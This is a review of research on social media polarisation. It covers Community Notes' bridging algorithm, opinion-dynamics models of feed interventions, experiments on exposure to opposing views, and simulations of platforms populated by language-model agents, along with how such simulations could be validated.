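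Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the bridging algorithm that replaced this rule. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, by a method called matrix factorisation:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*(rater) is the extra leniency of one rater. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm infers these positions from who agreed with whom in the past, without any information about anyone's politics. The remaining term, *i*(note), is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint and leniency. Twitter used this as the note's score and showed notes that scored at least 0.40.

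The fitting procedure finds values that predict the ratings well, but penalises large ones. The penalty is five times as heavy on the *μ* and *i* terms as on the viewpoint terms, so ratings are attributed to viewpoint as far as possible before they are attributed to a note's broad appeal.

In the following invented example, *μ* and the rater's leniency add up to 0.45, and nine in ten raters hold viewpoint 0.6.

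| | Partisan note | Broadly liked note |
|---|---|---|
| Note's viewpoint, *f*(note) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Note's score, *i*(note) | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at −0.6 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Passes the 84% rule? | Yes | Yes |
| Passes the bridging rule? | No | Yes |

In a survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. But the researchers had used that survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a later survey the reduction was 26%, though this survey also included notes that had scored too low for public display.

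### Ratings before and after the switch

Notes can improve without their contributors becoming less polarised. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before Twitter changed the rule on 28 February 2022 with the seven months after. They report a sample of 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, but the contributor figure adds the totals for the two periods, so it double-counts anyone active in both.

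The researchers built a network for each period, in which a tie runs from a rater to the person whose notes they rated. A tie is positive if the ratings are mostly favourable and negative if mostly unfavourable. The researchers dropped ties that were too uncertain, so in practice a tie requires at least two ratings. This left 1,464 contributors in the first network and 1,846 in the second.

Antagonism is the share of ties that are negative, and it rose from 0.320 to 0.390. Alignment measures how neatly the network splits into two camps. A computer search looks for the division into two groups that leaves the fewest misfits, meaning negative ties within a group or positive ties between groups. It then repeats the search after shuffling the positive and negative signs at random among the ties. Alignment is

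1 − (misfits in the real network ÷ average misfits in the shuffled networks).

The score fell from 0.740 to 0.649, meaning that for every 100 misfits in the shuffled networks, the real network had 26 before the change and about 35 after it. Contributors gave each other more bad ratings, but these followed camp lines less closely. Whether this counts as less polarisation depends on the definition, because the division into camps weakened while open disapproval, which is closer to affective polarisation, grew.

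The reported uncertainty is misleadingly small. The 95% interval for the first alignment score, 0.739 to 0.741, reflects only the randomness of the shuffling, not chance differences in who took part, which notes they rated and what was in the news. The study compares one network before the change with one after it, so it cannot show how much alignment would have varied without the change.

Bertani and colleagues also fitted the bridging algorithm's own model to both periods and found that contributors' estimated viewpoints were less sharply split into two clusters in the second. This evidence is less independent of the intervention than the network measures are. A change of model cannot explain the difference, since both periods used the same one, but a change in the data might. The number of raters rose from 6,155 to 12,813. The model penalises large values, which places people with few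 ratings nearer the middle, so an influx of occasional raters could blur the two clusters without anyone becoming more moderate. The scoring process also discards raters who are inactive or who disagree too often with the final verdicts, and it kept 36% of raters in the first period and 17% in the second.

The network measures avoid this problem because they come directly from the ratings. But the new rule was meant to change how contributors rate, so the measures are not independent of it. The platform told contributors in a banner that a note now needed agreement between people who had disagreed in the past. This gave anyone who wanted a note published a new reason to write and rate with the other side in mind, whatever they felt about that side. The study has no separate measure of contributors' feelings, such as a thermometer rating.

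It also does not clearly show that the notes improved. Outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the later ones scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5 on a scale from −100 to 100), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.155). The researchers chose these notes at random from all those contributors had written, so the test does not compare the notes that each rule would have selected.

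### What else changed in 2022

Twitter changed the rule for everyone at once, which left no comparison group, and other things changed in the same weeks. Twitter's *Building a better Birdwatch* announced that a small random group of US users would begin to see notes on tweets and could rate them. Until then, only the roughly 10,000 people in the programme had been able to see notes, according to Poynter (2022), which dates the change to the week after Russia invaded Ukraine. The war brought many false claims on a subject that may have divided contributors differently from the usual partisan disputes.

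To account for new arrivals, Bertani and colleagues rebuilt the second network using only people who had also been present in the first period. Alignment fell further, to 0.620, and antagonism rose further, to 0.446, so newcomers do not explain the pattern. But the first network still included people who later left, so the two networks do not contain exactly the same people. The check also cannot remove the effect of the war or of a change in topics.

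Twitter made further changes on 7 September, in the last month of the comparison. Digital Trends' *More Twitter users to soon see fact check notes on tweets* (2022) lists more contributors, wider display of notes and a new system to keep quality high. That month Twitter also introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match the eventual verdict on a note. New contributors need a minimum score to write notes. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this encouraged people to give easy "not helpful" ratings, which would explain the rise in antagonism. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the score existed for only the last of the seven months.

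Rating Impact raises a different doubt about how to interpret the viewpoint estimates. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the months before and after Rating Impact was introduced and found a similar movement towards the middle. The average distance of minority-side raters from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41, and the share of raters on the minority side fell from 42% to 36%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, viewpoint became a weaker predictor of ratings.

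Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as conformity: raters in the minority learned to anticipate the majority's verdict because they could lose the right to write notes if they disagreed with it. Their study is also a before-and-after comparison, and Elon Musk bought Twitter less than four weeks after their cut-off date, so it does not establish the cause either. But it shows why the shift that Bertani and colleagues found in early 2022 is ambiguous. Estimated viewpoints can converge because people have come to agree, or because they have learned which ratings the system rewards.

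## Mathematical models of opinion on networks

Researchers can use a mathematical model to calculate the effect of changing a platform's feed for everyone, even in ways that no platform has tried. They must first assume a rule for how people respond to one another's opinions. In most models used to design remedies, contact draws people's opinions together. If contact sometimes drives people apart, a remedy designed with such a model can increase polarisation.

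These models give each person a position on an issue and do not represent dislike, so polarisation in this section means issue polarisation unless stated otherwise.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the most widely used model of this kind in 1990. It gives each person *i* two opinions, both between −1 and 1. The innate opinion *s*ᵢ is what the person would think without any influence from others, and it never changes. The expressed opinion *z*ᵢ does change. The strength of the tie between persons *i* and *j* is *w*ᵢⱼ, which is zero if they have no contact. At each step, everyone averages their own innate opinion, which has a weight of 1, with the opinions their neighbours currently express:

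new *z*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*z*ⱼ) ÷ (1 + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ)

The symbol Σⱼ means a sum over all of person *i*'s neighbours. After enough steps, the opinions settle at

*z* = (*I* + *L*)⁻¹*s*

Here *s* and *z* are the lists of everyone's innate and expressed opinions, and *I* is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. *L* is the Laplacian, a matrix that describes the network. Its diagonal entry for person *i* is the total strength of that person's ties, and every other entry, in row *i* and column *j*, is −*w*ᵢⱼ. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse.

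Suppose there are only two people, with innate opinions of 1 and −1 and a tie of strength *w*. By symmetry their expressed opinions are always opposite, so *z*₁ = (1 − *wz*₁) ÷ (1 + *w*). The solution is *z*₁ = 1/(1 + 2*w*) and *z*₂ = −1/(1 + 2*w*).

*Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) defines polarisation as the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average expressed opinion. The average here is zero, so polarisation is *z*₁² + *z*₂². Disagreement is the sum, over all ties, of the tie's strength multiplied by the squared gap between the two people's expressed opinions. For two people this is *w*(*z*₁ − *z*₂)². *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) also uses internal conflict, the sum of squared gaps between each person's expressed and innate opinions.

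| Tie strength *w* | Expressed opinions | Polarisation | Disagreement | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | ±0.667 | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| 1 | ±0.333 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.889 |

If a platform shows the two people more of each other's posts, and the strength of their tie, *w*, rises from 0.25 to 1, polarisation falls by three-quarters. Disagreement does not change, because the squared gap between their opinions falls to a quarter of its old size while the tie becomes four times as strong. Whether a researcher judged the change a success would therefore depend on whether they measured polarisation or disagreement.

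Chitra and Musco state a conservation law: polarisation, plus twice the disagreement, plus internal conflict always equals the spread of the innate opinions, which is 2 in this example. Disagreement is unchanged, so when polarisation falls by 0.667, internal conflict must rise by the same amount. The two people now express opinions much further from those they would hold alone. The model does not distinguish between people who have been persuaded and people who have learned to keep quiet.

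The tie strength *w* between two people combines how often they see each other's posts with how much those posts shift their opinions. A platform controls only exposure, so doubling exposure doubles *w* only if people remain equally open to persuasion.

### Choosing which ties to add

Musco and colleagues looked for the network that minimises the sum of polarisation and disagreement. They illustrate the trade-off with three people whose innate opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0, 0 and 1. The platform can recommend one tie of strength 1. If it connects the two who agree, nobody's opinion moves, so disagreement is zero and polarisation stays at 0.667. If it connects one of them to the person at 1, their opinions settle at 1/3 and 2/3. Disagreement rises to 0.111 but polarisation falls to 0.222, so the sum is 0.333 rather than 0.667.

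Their derivation shows that slightly strengthening a tie lowers the sum at a rate equal to the squared gap between the two people's expressed opinions. A new tie therefore never raises the sum, and the best small change is always to connect the two people whose expressed opinions differ most. The advice to connect opponents follows directly from the averaging rule, so calculations with this model cannot test whether the advice is good.

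Musco and colleagues also applied the method to 548 Twitter users who had discussed the 2013 Delhi election and 556 Reddit users who had posted in a politics forum. They kept the total strength of all ties constant but allowed it to be redistributed among any pairs of users. The sum fell from 199.84 to 30.11 on Twitter and from 138.02 to 0.0022 on Reddit, where the reduction was roughly 60,000-fold. The networks with the lowest sums looked more like random mixing than like two camps.

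The Reddit figure depends heavily on how little weight the model gives to people's own views. The network had 8,969 ties of strength 1, or about 32 per user, and each user's innate opinion had a weight of 1. The average user's own view therefore made up about 3% of what they expressed. No platform could carry out the remedy either, since the best network spread its ties over 103,050 of the 154,290 possible pairs. A sparser version with 7,521 ties did just as well, but it was also a new network rather than a modest change to the old one.

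Later work makes smaller changes to the network. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2026) targets the same sum but keeps existing ties and adds a small number of new ones, choosing at each step the tie that reduces the sum most.

In *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks*, Gehlot, Gan and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the perception gap, a measure that does not depend on how people influence each other. It compares the average opinion in each person's circle, including their own, with the average in the whole network. In the two-person example, the gap is 2 without a tie, because each person sees only their own opinion. With a tie, both see the true average of zero, so the gap is zero whether or not either of them changes their mind. Gehlot and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within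 any fixed factor of the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But simple methods came close to the best result on real network data.

Platforms often suggest friends of friends, who tend to resemble the people a user already knows. According to Gehlot and colleagues' summary, Bhalla and colleagues found that such suggestions amplify polarisation when users have confirmation bias, whereas random suggestions reduce it.

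### Filter bubbles in the averaging model

Chitra and Musco added a platform to the Friedkin-Johnsen model to study the filter bubble, the idea that personalised feeds isolate people among those who agree with them. In each round, users' opinions settle, and the platform then adjusts tie strengths to reduce disagreement, on the assumption that people engage more with content they agree with. The platform cannot change any user's total tie strength, and a parameter *ε* limits its total change to the original network.

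In the same Twitter and Reddit data, polarisation rose about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit when *ε* was 0.5. Disagreement, which the platform was supposed to reduce, also rose on Reddit unless *ε* was at least 0.7.

To explain why small changes had such large effects, Chitra and Musco analysed a network of two equal camps with innate opinions of 1 and −1. If each person has on average *c* ties to the other camp, polarisation as a share of its maximum is approximately

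1/(2*c* + 1)²

This is the two-person result with *c* in place of *w*. Ties within a camp don't appear in the formula. If each person has 13 ties across the divide, polarisation is 1/729 of its maximum, and cutting all those ties would raise it to the maximum without changing anyone's innate opinion. Chitra and Musco call the state before the cut a fragile consensus.

The 700-fold increase on Reddit must also have started from a very low base. Polarisation among 556 people cannot exceed 556 on this measure, so it was at most about 0.8 before the platform intervened. The researchers estimated each user's expressed opinion by averaging sentiment scores from several posts, and these averages evidently differed very little. They calculated innate opinions by working backwards through the model's equation, so those estimates are sound only if people form opinions as the model assumes. The result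 shows that filtering can undo a consensus that depends on contact, but it is weak evidence about how much a feed could divide people who already differ.

Chitra and Musco's proposed fix adds a penalty to the platform's objective, proportional to the sum of the squared tie strengths. Squaring penalises a few strong ties more than many weak ones, so the platform spreads its adjustments widely. Compared with no filtering, polarisation then rose by at most 4%, whatever the value of *ε*, and disagreement by at most 5%. A platform that filtered to reduce disagreement would therefore achieve little.

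The fix also applies only to a platform that profits from agreement. In 2023, X weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like, and people often reply to posts they dislike. A platform with those incentives might strengthen ties between opponents, which in this model would reduce polarisation. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the audit in which X's ranked political tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side, although the audit measured feelings rather than the opinions the model describes.

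### Biased assimilation

An averaging model cannot make people more extreme than they started. By the conservation law, polarisation in the Friedkin-Johnsen model never exceeds the spread of innate opinions, so in this model a feed can do no worse than leave people uninfluenced. Similarly, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) prove in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* that repeated averaging in the simpler model without innate opinions never increases disagreement across ties, however strongly people prefer contacts who resemble them.

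Dandekar and colleagues therefore built a model around biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's view and to scrutinise evidence against it. Let *x*, between 0 and 1, be a person's support for a proposal, and let *m* be the average support among that person's contacts. If the person gives no separate weight to their previous opinion, the rule is

new *x* = *x*ᵇ*m* ÷ [*x*ᵇ*m* + (1 − *x*)ᵇ(1 − *m*)]

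The exponent *b* measures bias. When it is zero, the person adopts the average. Suppose someone with support of 0.8 sees balanced content, so *m* is 0.5. With *b* at 0.5, support falls to 0.67. With *b* at 2, it rises to 0.94, because the person gives more weight to the favourable half than to the unfavourable half.

A feed with average support of only 0.3 still raises this strongly biased person's support, to 0.87. A feed with average support of 0.1 lowers it to 0.64, and continued exposure would eventually move the person to the opposite extreme. In this model, a small amount of opposing content can therefore backfire even though a very large amount would persuade.

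The value of *b* also determines whether mixing two groups can bring them to consensus. Dandekar and colleagues analysed two equal groups that start on opposite sides, with ties *h* times as dense within groups as between them. The groups reach consensus if *b* is below 2/(*h* + 1), settle at a lasting disagreement if *b* is between that value and 1, and go to opposite extremes if *b* is 1 or more. With *b* at 0.6, for example, reducing *h* from 3 to 2 turns lasting disagreement into consensus. With *b* at 1, the groups still go to opposite extremes after any reduction that leaves *h* above 1.

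The researchers applied the same idea to recommendations, modelling readers who own red and blue books. An algorithm counted as polarising if the books a reader accepted were more one-sided than the reader's existing collection. One algorithm traced many random paths from a reader to other owners of the same books, and recommended the book it reached most often. It was polarising even for unbiased readers, who accepted red and blue books equally readily. Two others, which picked a random book from the reader's collection and recommended something similar, were polarising only for biased readers. Replacing the first algorithm with either of the others would help unbiased readers in this model, but biased readers would still become more one-sided.

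### Contact that repels

Under repulsion, people move away from opinions they encounter. The two-person example can represent this with a negative tie. At *w* = −0.25, expressed opinions are ±2 and polarisation is 8, compared with 2 when the pair have no contact. More contact now increases polarisation, although it reduced it when influence was positive. Opinions of ±2 lie outside the model's scale, but polarisation also quadruples within the scale. If the innate opinions are ±0.5, the expressed opinions are ±1 and polarisation rises from 0.5 to 2.

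*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) compares feed designs when simulated people can be repelled by distant opinions and when they cannot. With repulsion, people move towards opinions less than 0.3 away from their own, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from anything more distant. A neutral platform shows content without regard to opinion, a similarity platform favours opinions close to the user's own, and a controversy platform favours opinions about 0.8 away.

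When opinions could only attract each other, the neutral platform reduced fragmentation and the similarity platform preserved echo chambers. Adding repulsion reversed this ranking. By the end of the simulation, people's average distance from the centre was about 1.00 (the maximum) on the neutral platform, 0.95 on the controversy platform and 0.79 on the similarity platform, which limited repulsion by keeping opponents apart.

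This happens because people on the neutral platform give more of their attention to the opposing camp. When the two camps stand at 0.5 and −0.5, that share is half on the neutral platform and about 1.8% on the similarity platform. The camps move apart at a speed proportional to this share, so they separate about 28 times as fast on the neutral platform. They still separate on the similarity platform, however, and the ranking at the end of the simulation could change later.

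### Experiments on exposure to opponents

Araújo describes repulsion as a contested mechanism. The best-known evidence of a backfire comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). The researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group money to spend a month following an automated account that posted messages from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

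This result contradicts simple averaging, at least for the Republicans, but it fits both repulsion and biased assimilation. Distinguishing between those two would require varying how much opposing content people see. A very one-sided feed of opposing content should eventually persuade readers under biased assimilation, but drive them further away under repulsion.

Other field experiments have not found the same backfire. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail and colleagues' result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarisation. The two findings are compatible, because the Twitter experiment measured positions on policy and the Facebook result concerns dislike. The news outlets in the Facebook experiment may also provoke less resistance than the partisan figures in the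 Twitter one. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a trial with 23,377 users in which more content from the other side produced no measurable change in dislike or ideological extremity.

The speaker's identity may matter more than the distance between opinions. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment in which more than 3,200 people in Britain and the United States read counterarguments to their views. Both affective and ideological polarisation were lower when the counterargument came from a supporter of the reader's own party than when it came from an opponent or a non-partisan. These results were weaker after correction for the number of tests, so the evidence is modest. The other features of the debate that the researchers varied had no detectable effect on polarisation. Because the comparison was between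 speakers, it does not show whether reading an opponent's argument is worse than reading none.

The review *Opinion dynamics* concludes that some experiments have observed backfire, but that neither distance between opinions nor dislike of the source reliably produces it. Araújo similarly reports that analyses of friendship networks over time support repulsion, while controlled laboratory experiments find little sign of it. The laboratory evidence deserves more weight because influence can be confused with choice of friends in network data, as Shalizi and Thomas described. Repulsion therefore does not seem to be the usual response to opposing views.

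Repulsion might matter even if only a minority responded that way. Suppose that contact creates ties of 0.25 in some pairs and −0.25 in others, and that each pair has innate opinions of 1 and −1. Contact lowers polarisation from 2 to 0.889 in each attracted pair and raises it from 2 to 8 in each repelled pair, so the average rises if more than about 16% of pairs repel. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumption that repulsion grows in proportion to distance, but the example shows why a remedy's average effect can depend on a small group.

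### A model of what people read

Researchers can avoid choosing an influence rule by modelling what people read and leaving opinions fixed. D'Ignazi and colleagues did this in the popularity-ranking model behind the two experiments described earlier. A reader's chance of clicking on an article depends on its position in the list and on how its political stance compares with the reader's. In their data, each step up the list made a click about 9% more likely, so an article at the top of a list of ten was about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the same article at the bottom.

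A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + *η*, where *η* is the reward for active engagement. For readers in other political groups, the article gains only 1 − *λ* times as much, where *λ* is the degree of personalisation. The second experiment compared a ranking with both parameters set to zero against one with *η* at 100 and *λ* at 1.

Extreme readers like or share about half of what they click on, so when *η* is 100, each of their clicks adds an average of about 51 to an article's popularity, compared with 31 for a reader who reacts 30% of the time. Articles that attract extreme readers therefore climb the list, and their higher position draws more clicks from other readers.

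D'Ignazi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 250 readers for each ranking rule, then compared the results with the second experiment. The simulated and observed values had a correlation of 0.88 across the eight combinations of topic and ranking rule, both for how extreme the chosen articles were and for how far apart left and right readers' choices were. This is a stronger test than the filter-bubble models have undergone, because the researchers estimated behaviour in one experiment and predicted the outcome of another. But a high correlation shows only that the simulated values rise and fall with the observed ones, and some of the agreement may reflect differences between topics that were already visible in the first experiment. The simulations predicted that the engagement-driven ranking would separate left and right readers on every topic, but the experiment did not confirm this for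 gender policies.

Researchers would have to add an influence rule to the model to predict attitudes as well as clicks. Left- and right-leaning readers in the second experiment clicked more on extreme articles from their own side and less on articles from the other side. Both changes would push their opinions toward the extremes under an attraction rule, but under a repulsion rule, reading less from the other side would slow that movement.

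## Simulated platforms populated by language models

Mathematical models of opinion need an explicit rule for how people influence one another. In a generative social simulation, researchers instead use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. The LLM produces the behaviour of simulated users, called agents.

Each agent has a persona, a short description that may include age, party, opinions and hobbies. Researchers often draw these details from a real person's survey answers. At each step, the program picks an agent, sends the LLM the persona and part of the agent's feed, and asks what this person would do. The answer may be a new post, a repost or a decision to follow someone. The program adds it to the simulated platform, which changes what other agents see. To test a remedy, researchers change the rule that fills the feeds and run the simulation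 again.

A full rollout is easy to simulate on these platforms, because every agent can receive the new feed and the follower network can change in response. Language-model agents can also respond to the wording of posts. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, showed agents a post in favour of remote work, sometimes with an extra sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed. On an opinion scale from −1 to 1, agents who disagreed moved towards the author by an average of 0.23 after the polite version and 0.06 after the rude one. A model that represents a post only by its position would treat the two versions identically.

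### A bridging feed for 500 agents

Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, used the method to compare three feeds. They based 500 personas on Twitter users who had answered the 2020 American National Election Study, and used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to generate the personas' behaviour. Each agent followed 30 others, mostly with similar politics. Agents shared and commented on news stories from 1 July 2020, and could like or reply to each other's posts. The simulation covered roughly one day of activity.

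An automated classifier scored the toxicity of the conversations, meaning how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable they were. The cross-party shares below are calculated from the index the researchers reported.

| Feed | Toxicity | Comments that crossed party lines | Likes that crossed party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 6% | 2% |
| Popular posts from all accounts | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
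| Posts with the most likes from the other party | 0.07 | 67% | 41% |

Showing popular posts from everyone increased contact between the parties but also made conversations more toxic. The bridging feed increased contact much more and had the lowest toxicity of the three feeds.

Part of this result follows from the ranking rule, since a feed that selects posts with likes from the other party will tend to collect more such likes. The fall in toxicity is more informative, but it may come from a change of subject. The bridging feed emphasised topics that cut across party lines, such as LGBTQ representation in country music, so agents may not have become more civil about the topics that divide them. Törnberg and colleagues also report only one figure per feed for each measure and do not indicate how much the figures vary between runs.

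The simulation did not measure whether agents came to like their opponents more. Törnberg and colleagues present it as a way to explore possible outcomes before testing a design on people, especially where a human experiment would be impractical or risky.

### Six interventions on a minimal platform

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a longer simulation in which agents built the follower network themselves. The 500 agents again had personas from the election survey and ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could write a post about the news, repost something or follow another user. The agent's timeline contained five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from other accounts. Larooij and Törnberg ran each version of the platform five times.

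Three familiar problems appeared in the basic version. One was that agents mostly followed members of their own party. The researchers measured this with the E–I index, which subtracts same-party ties from cross-party ties and divides by the total, so −1 means no ties cross party lines. The average was −0.84, or about 8 cross-party ties in every 100.

Attention was also highly concentrated. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

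The third problem was that more partisan users attracted more attention, but this pattern was weak. The correlation between partisanship and followers was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. In one of the five runs the correlation was 0.01. For reposts, the average correlation was 0.09.

Four of the interventions changed how the program chose the five posts from strangers:

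- The chronological version showed the newest posts. It differs from the usual chronological feed, which contains only followed accounts.
- Downplaying dominant voices favoured posts with few reposts.
- Boosting the other side favoured authors whose politics were far from the agent's own.
- The bridging version favoured posts that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning.

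Of the other two, one hid follower and repost counts, and the other hid users' biographies when an agent was deciding whom to follow. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Version | Most followers for one user | Most reposts for one post | Same-party following | Link between partisanship and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | 203 | 243 | −0.84 | 0.11 for followers, 0.09 for reposts |
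| Chronological | 56 | 57 | No improvement | Stronger |
| Downplay dominant voices | 132 | 121 | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Boost the other side | 188 | 181 | Little change | Little change |
| Bridging | 168 | 180 | −0.74 | Much weaker |
| Hide counts | 190 | 169 | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change | Little change |

The chronological version spread attention most evenly, cutting the Gini coefficient to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. But it also strengthened the link between partisanship and attention. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are ordinary, though they did not test this.

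Bridging was the only version that substantially weakened that link, and it raised cross-party ties from about 8 to 13 in every 100. However, attention became slightly more concentrated overall, because the feed kept showing posts from a small, high-scoring set. The size of the gain in cross-party ties is uncertain, because one run of the basic platform scored −0.74 without any intervention, the same as the bridging average.

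Agents also followed fewer accounts under bridging, an average of 5.9 compared with 6.9 on the basic platform. When the researchers hid follower and repost counts, the average rose to 8.4. The explanations that agents generated often cited follower counts as a sign of influence, so the agents may have been less selective without the counts.

Larooij and Törnberg treat these results as upper bounds on what a real platform could achieve, because they implemented the interventions in an extreme form. But the four feed interventions left half of each timeline unchanged, so a redesign of the whole timeline might achieve more.

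### Is ranking or architecture to blame?

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the three problems may be caused by the architecture of social media. They propose that emotional and partisan reposts determine which accounts become visible and so gain followers, which in turn determines what people see and repost next. In their view, the simulation shows that this can happen without recommendation algorithms.

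However, the basic platform had a recommendation algorithm, since half of each timeline was popular posts from strangers. The chronological version is a better test because it removed popularity from the choice of those posts. Same-party following did not fall and partisan users' advantage grew, so neither depends on engagement ranking in this simulation. But the most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203, so ranking caused much of the concentration of attention. On a real platform, ranking may also worsen the other two problems by reinforcing users' own biases, as in the earlier invented example.

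The simulation also does not isolate the proposed mechanism, because none of the six interventions removed reposting or made following independent of it. An alternative explanation is that the LLM reproduces stereotypes of partisans, so that an agent described as a Republican follows other Republicans more often than a real Republican would. Hiding biographies barely changed same-party following, but that does not rule this out, because agents could still see one another's posts and still had partisan personas. If stereotyping is the cause, the problem comes partly from the simulated users, and changing the platform's architecture might not help real ones.

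### Simulations in which opinions change

Larooij and Törnberg measured segregation and attention, but not changes in opinion. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, gave each agent a position between −1 and 1 and measured polarisation as the variance of those positions. They tested remedies against a few manipulative accounts that posted often from extreme positions. They used a synthetic network and the same Twitter and Reddit data as Chitra and Musco, and averaged their results over ten runs.

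Some remedies made some agents moderators. Neutral moderators always posted from the midpoint, while contrarian moderators took the opposite side from most of their neighbours. Other remedies acted on the whole network by adding neutral content, showing agents random earlier posts, creating new ties, filtering extreme posts or making all agents more active.

These measures generally reduced polarisation when manipulators were present, but not to the level seen without manipulators. Making everyone more active had a notable effect because the manipulators no longer dominated the conversation. Contrarian moderators generally worked better than neutral ones in highly polarised networks. Without manipulators, however, they could increase polarisation by showing extreme opinions to moderate users. A platform would therefore need to know whether manipulation was under way before using contrarian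 moderators. The trends were similar across three LLMs, but the effect sizes varied.

The October 2026 study by Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues compared networks with and without recommendations. In its main experiments, 100 agents discussed remote work over 200 steps, with one agent posting at each step. Recommendations either created new ties between similar users or showed individual posts to additional users. Without recommendations, the final variance was 0.64 out of a maximum of 1. The four types of recommendation raised it by between 0.05 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10) and 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21).

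Recommendations also led agents to read more posts. When the researchers stopped each simulation at the same total number of posts read, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. Part of the original effect therefore came from how many posts agents read, rather than from which agents were shown each post. An intervention that changes both would need a similar check.

### The influence rule inside the language model

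The same study shows that a simulation using an LLM still depends on an assumption about influence, but the assumption is inside the model, where it is harder to see. The researchers tested three LLMs on single posts, varying the positions of author and reader. After reading a post from the opposite side, agents moved further towards their own extreme in 27% of cases with DeepSeek, 31% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40% with GPT-4o-mini. Experiments on people do not reliably produce this backfire effect.

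After reading a more moderate post from their own side, agents became more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases. A rule based on averaging would always move them towards the middle, so some of the polarisation in the simulated networks may reflect a tendency of the LLM. Two of the models also tended to shift opinions in one direction whatever the post said, by an average of 0.029 towards the negative end with DeepSeek and 0.022 towards the positive end with GPT-4.1-mini. These shifts are small for a single post but can add up as an agent reads more.

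Practical constraints also limit which LLMs researchers use. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), a study of repeated posts on simulated social media, piloted seven models and dropped three. One kept commenting on the feed when it should have been rating statements, another gave answers that were hard to process automatically, and a third wrote explanations over the length limit. These are good reasons to drop a model, but they do not show that the remaining four behave more like people.

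### What would validate a simulation?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that used interacting LLM agents to represent people. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as asking human raters or another LLM whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. Roughly half included an objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider an improvement on older agent-based models.

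These comparisons often tested something irrelevant to the simulation's purpose, such as whether simulated posts read like real tweets. To learn how a feed affects behaviour, researchers need to compare how agents and people share posts, follow accounts and respond to what they see.

Resemblance to a known social pattern is also weak evidence, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Follower counts, for example, might become unequal because the feed favours popular accounts or because agents copy one another too readily. The review describes a simulation of Reddit in which early likes and dislikes influenced agents' later reactions more strongly than they influence people's. Such exaggerated copying would make attention look more concentrated than it would be among people.

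LLMs may also reproduce findings from their training data, a problem known as data leakage. That data probably includes published research on echo chambers, so if simulated agents form echo chambers, the result may not be independent evidence for that research.

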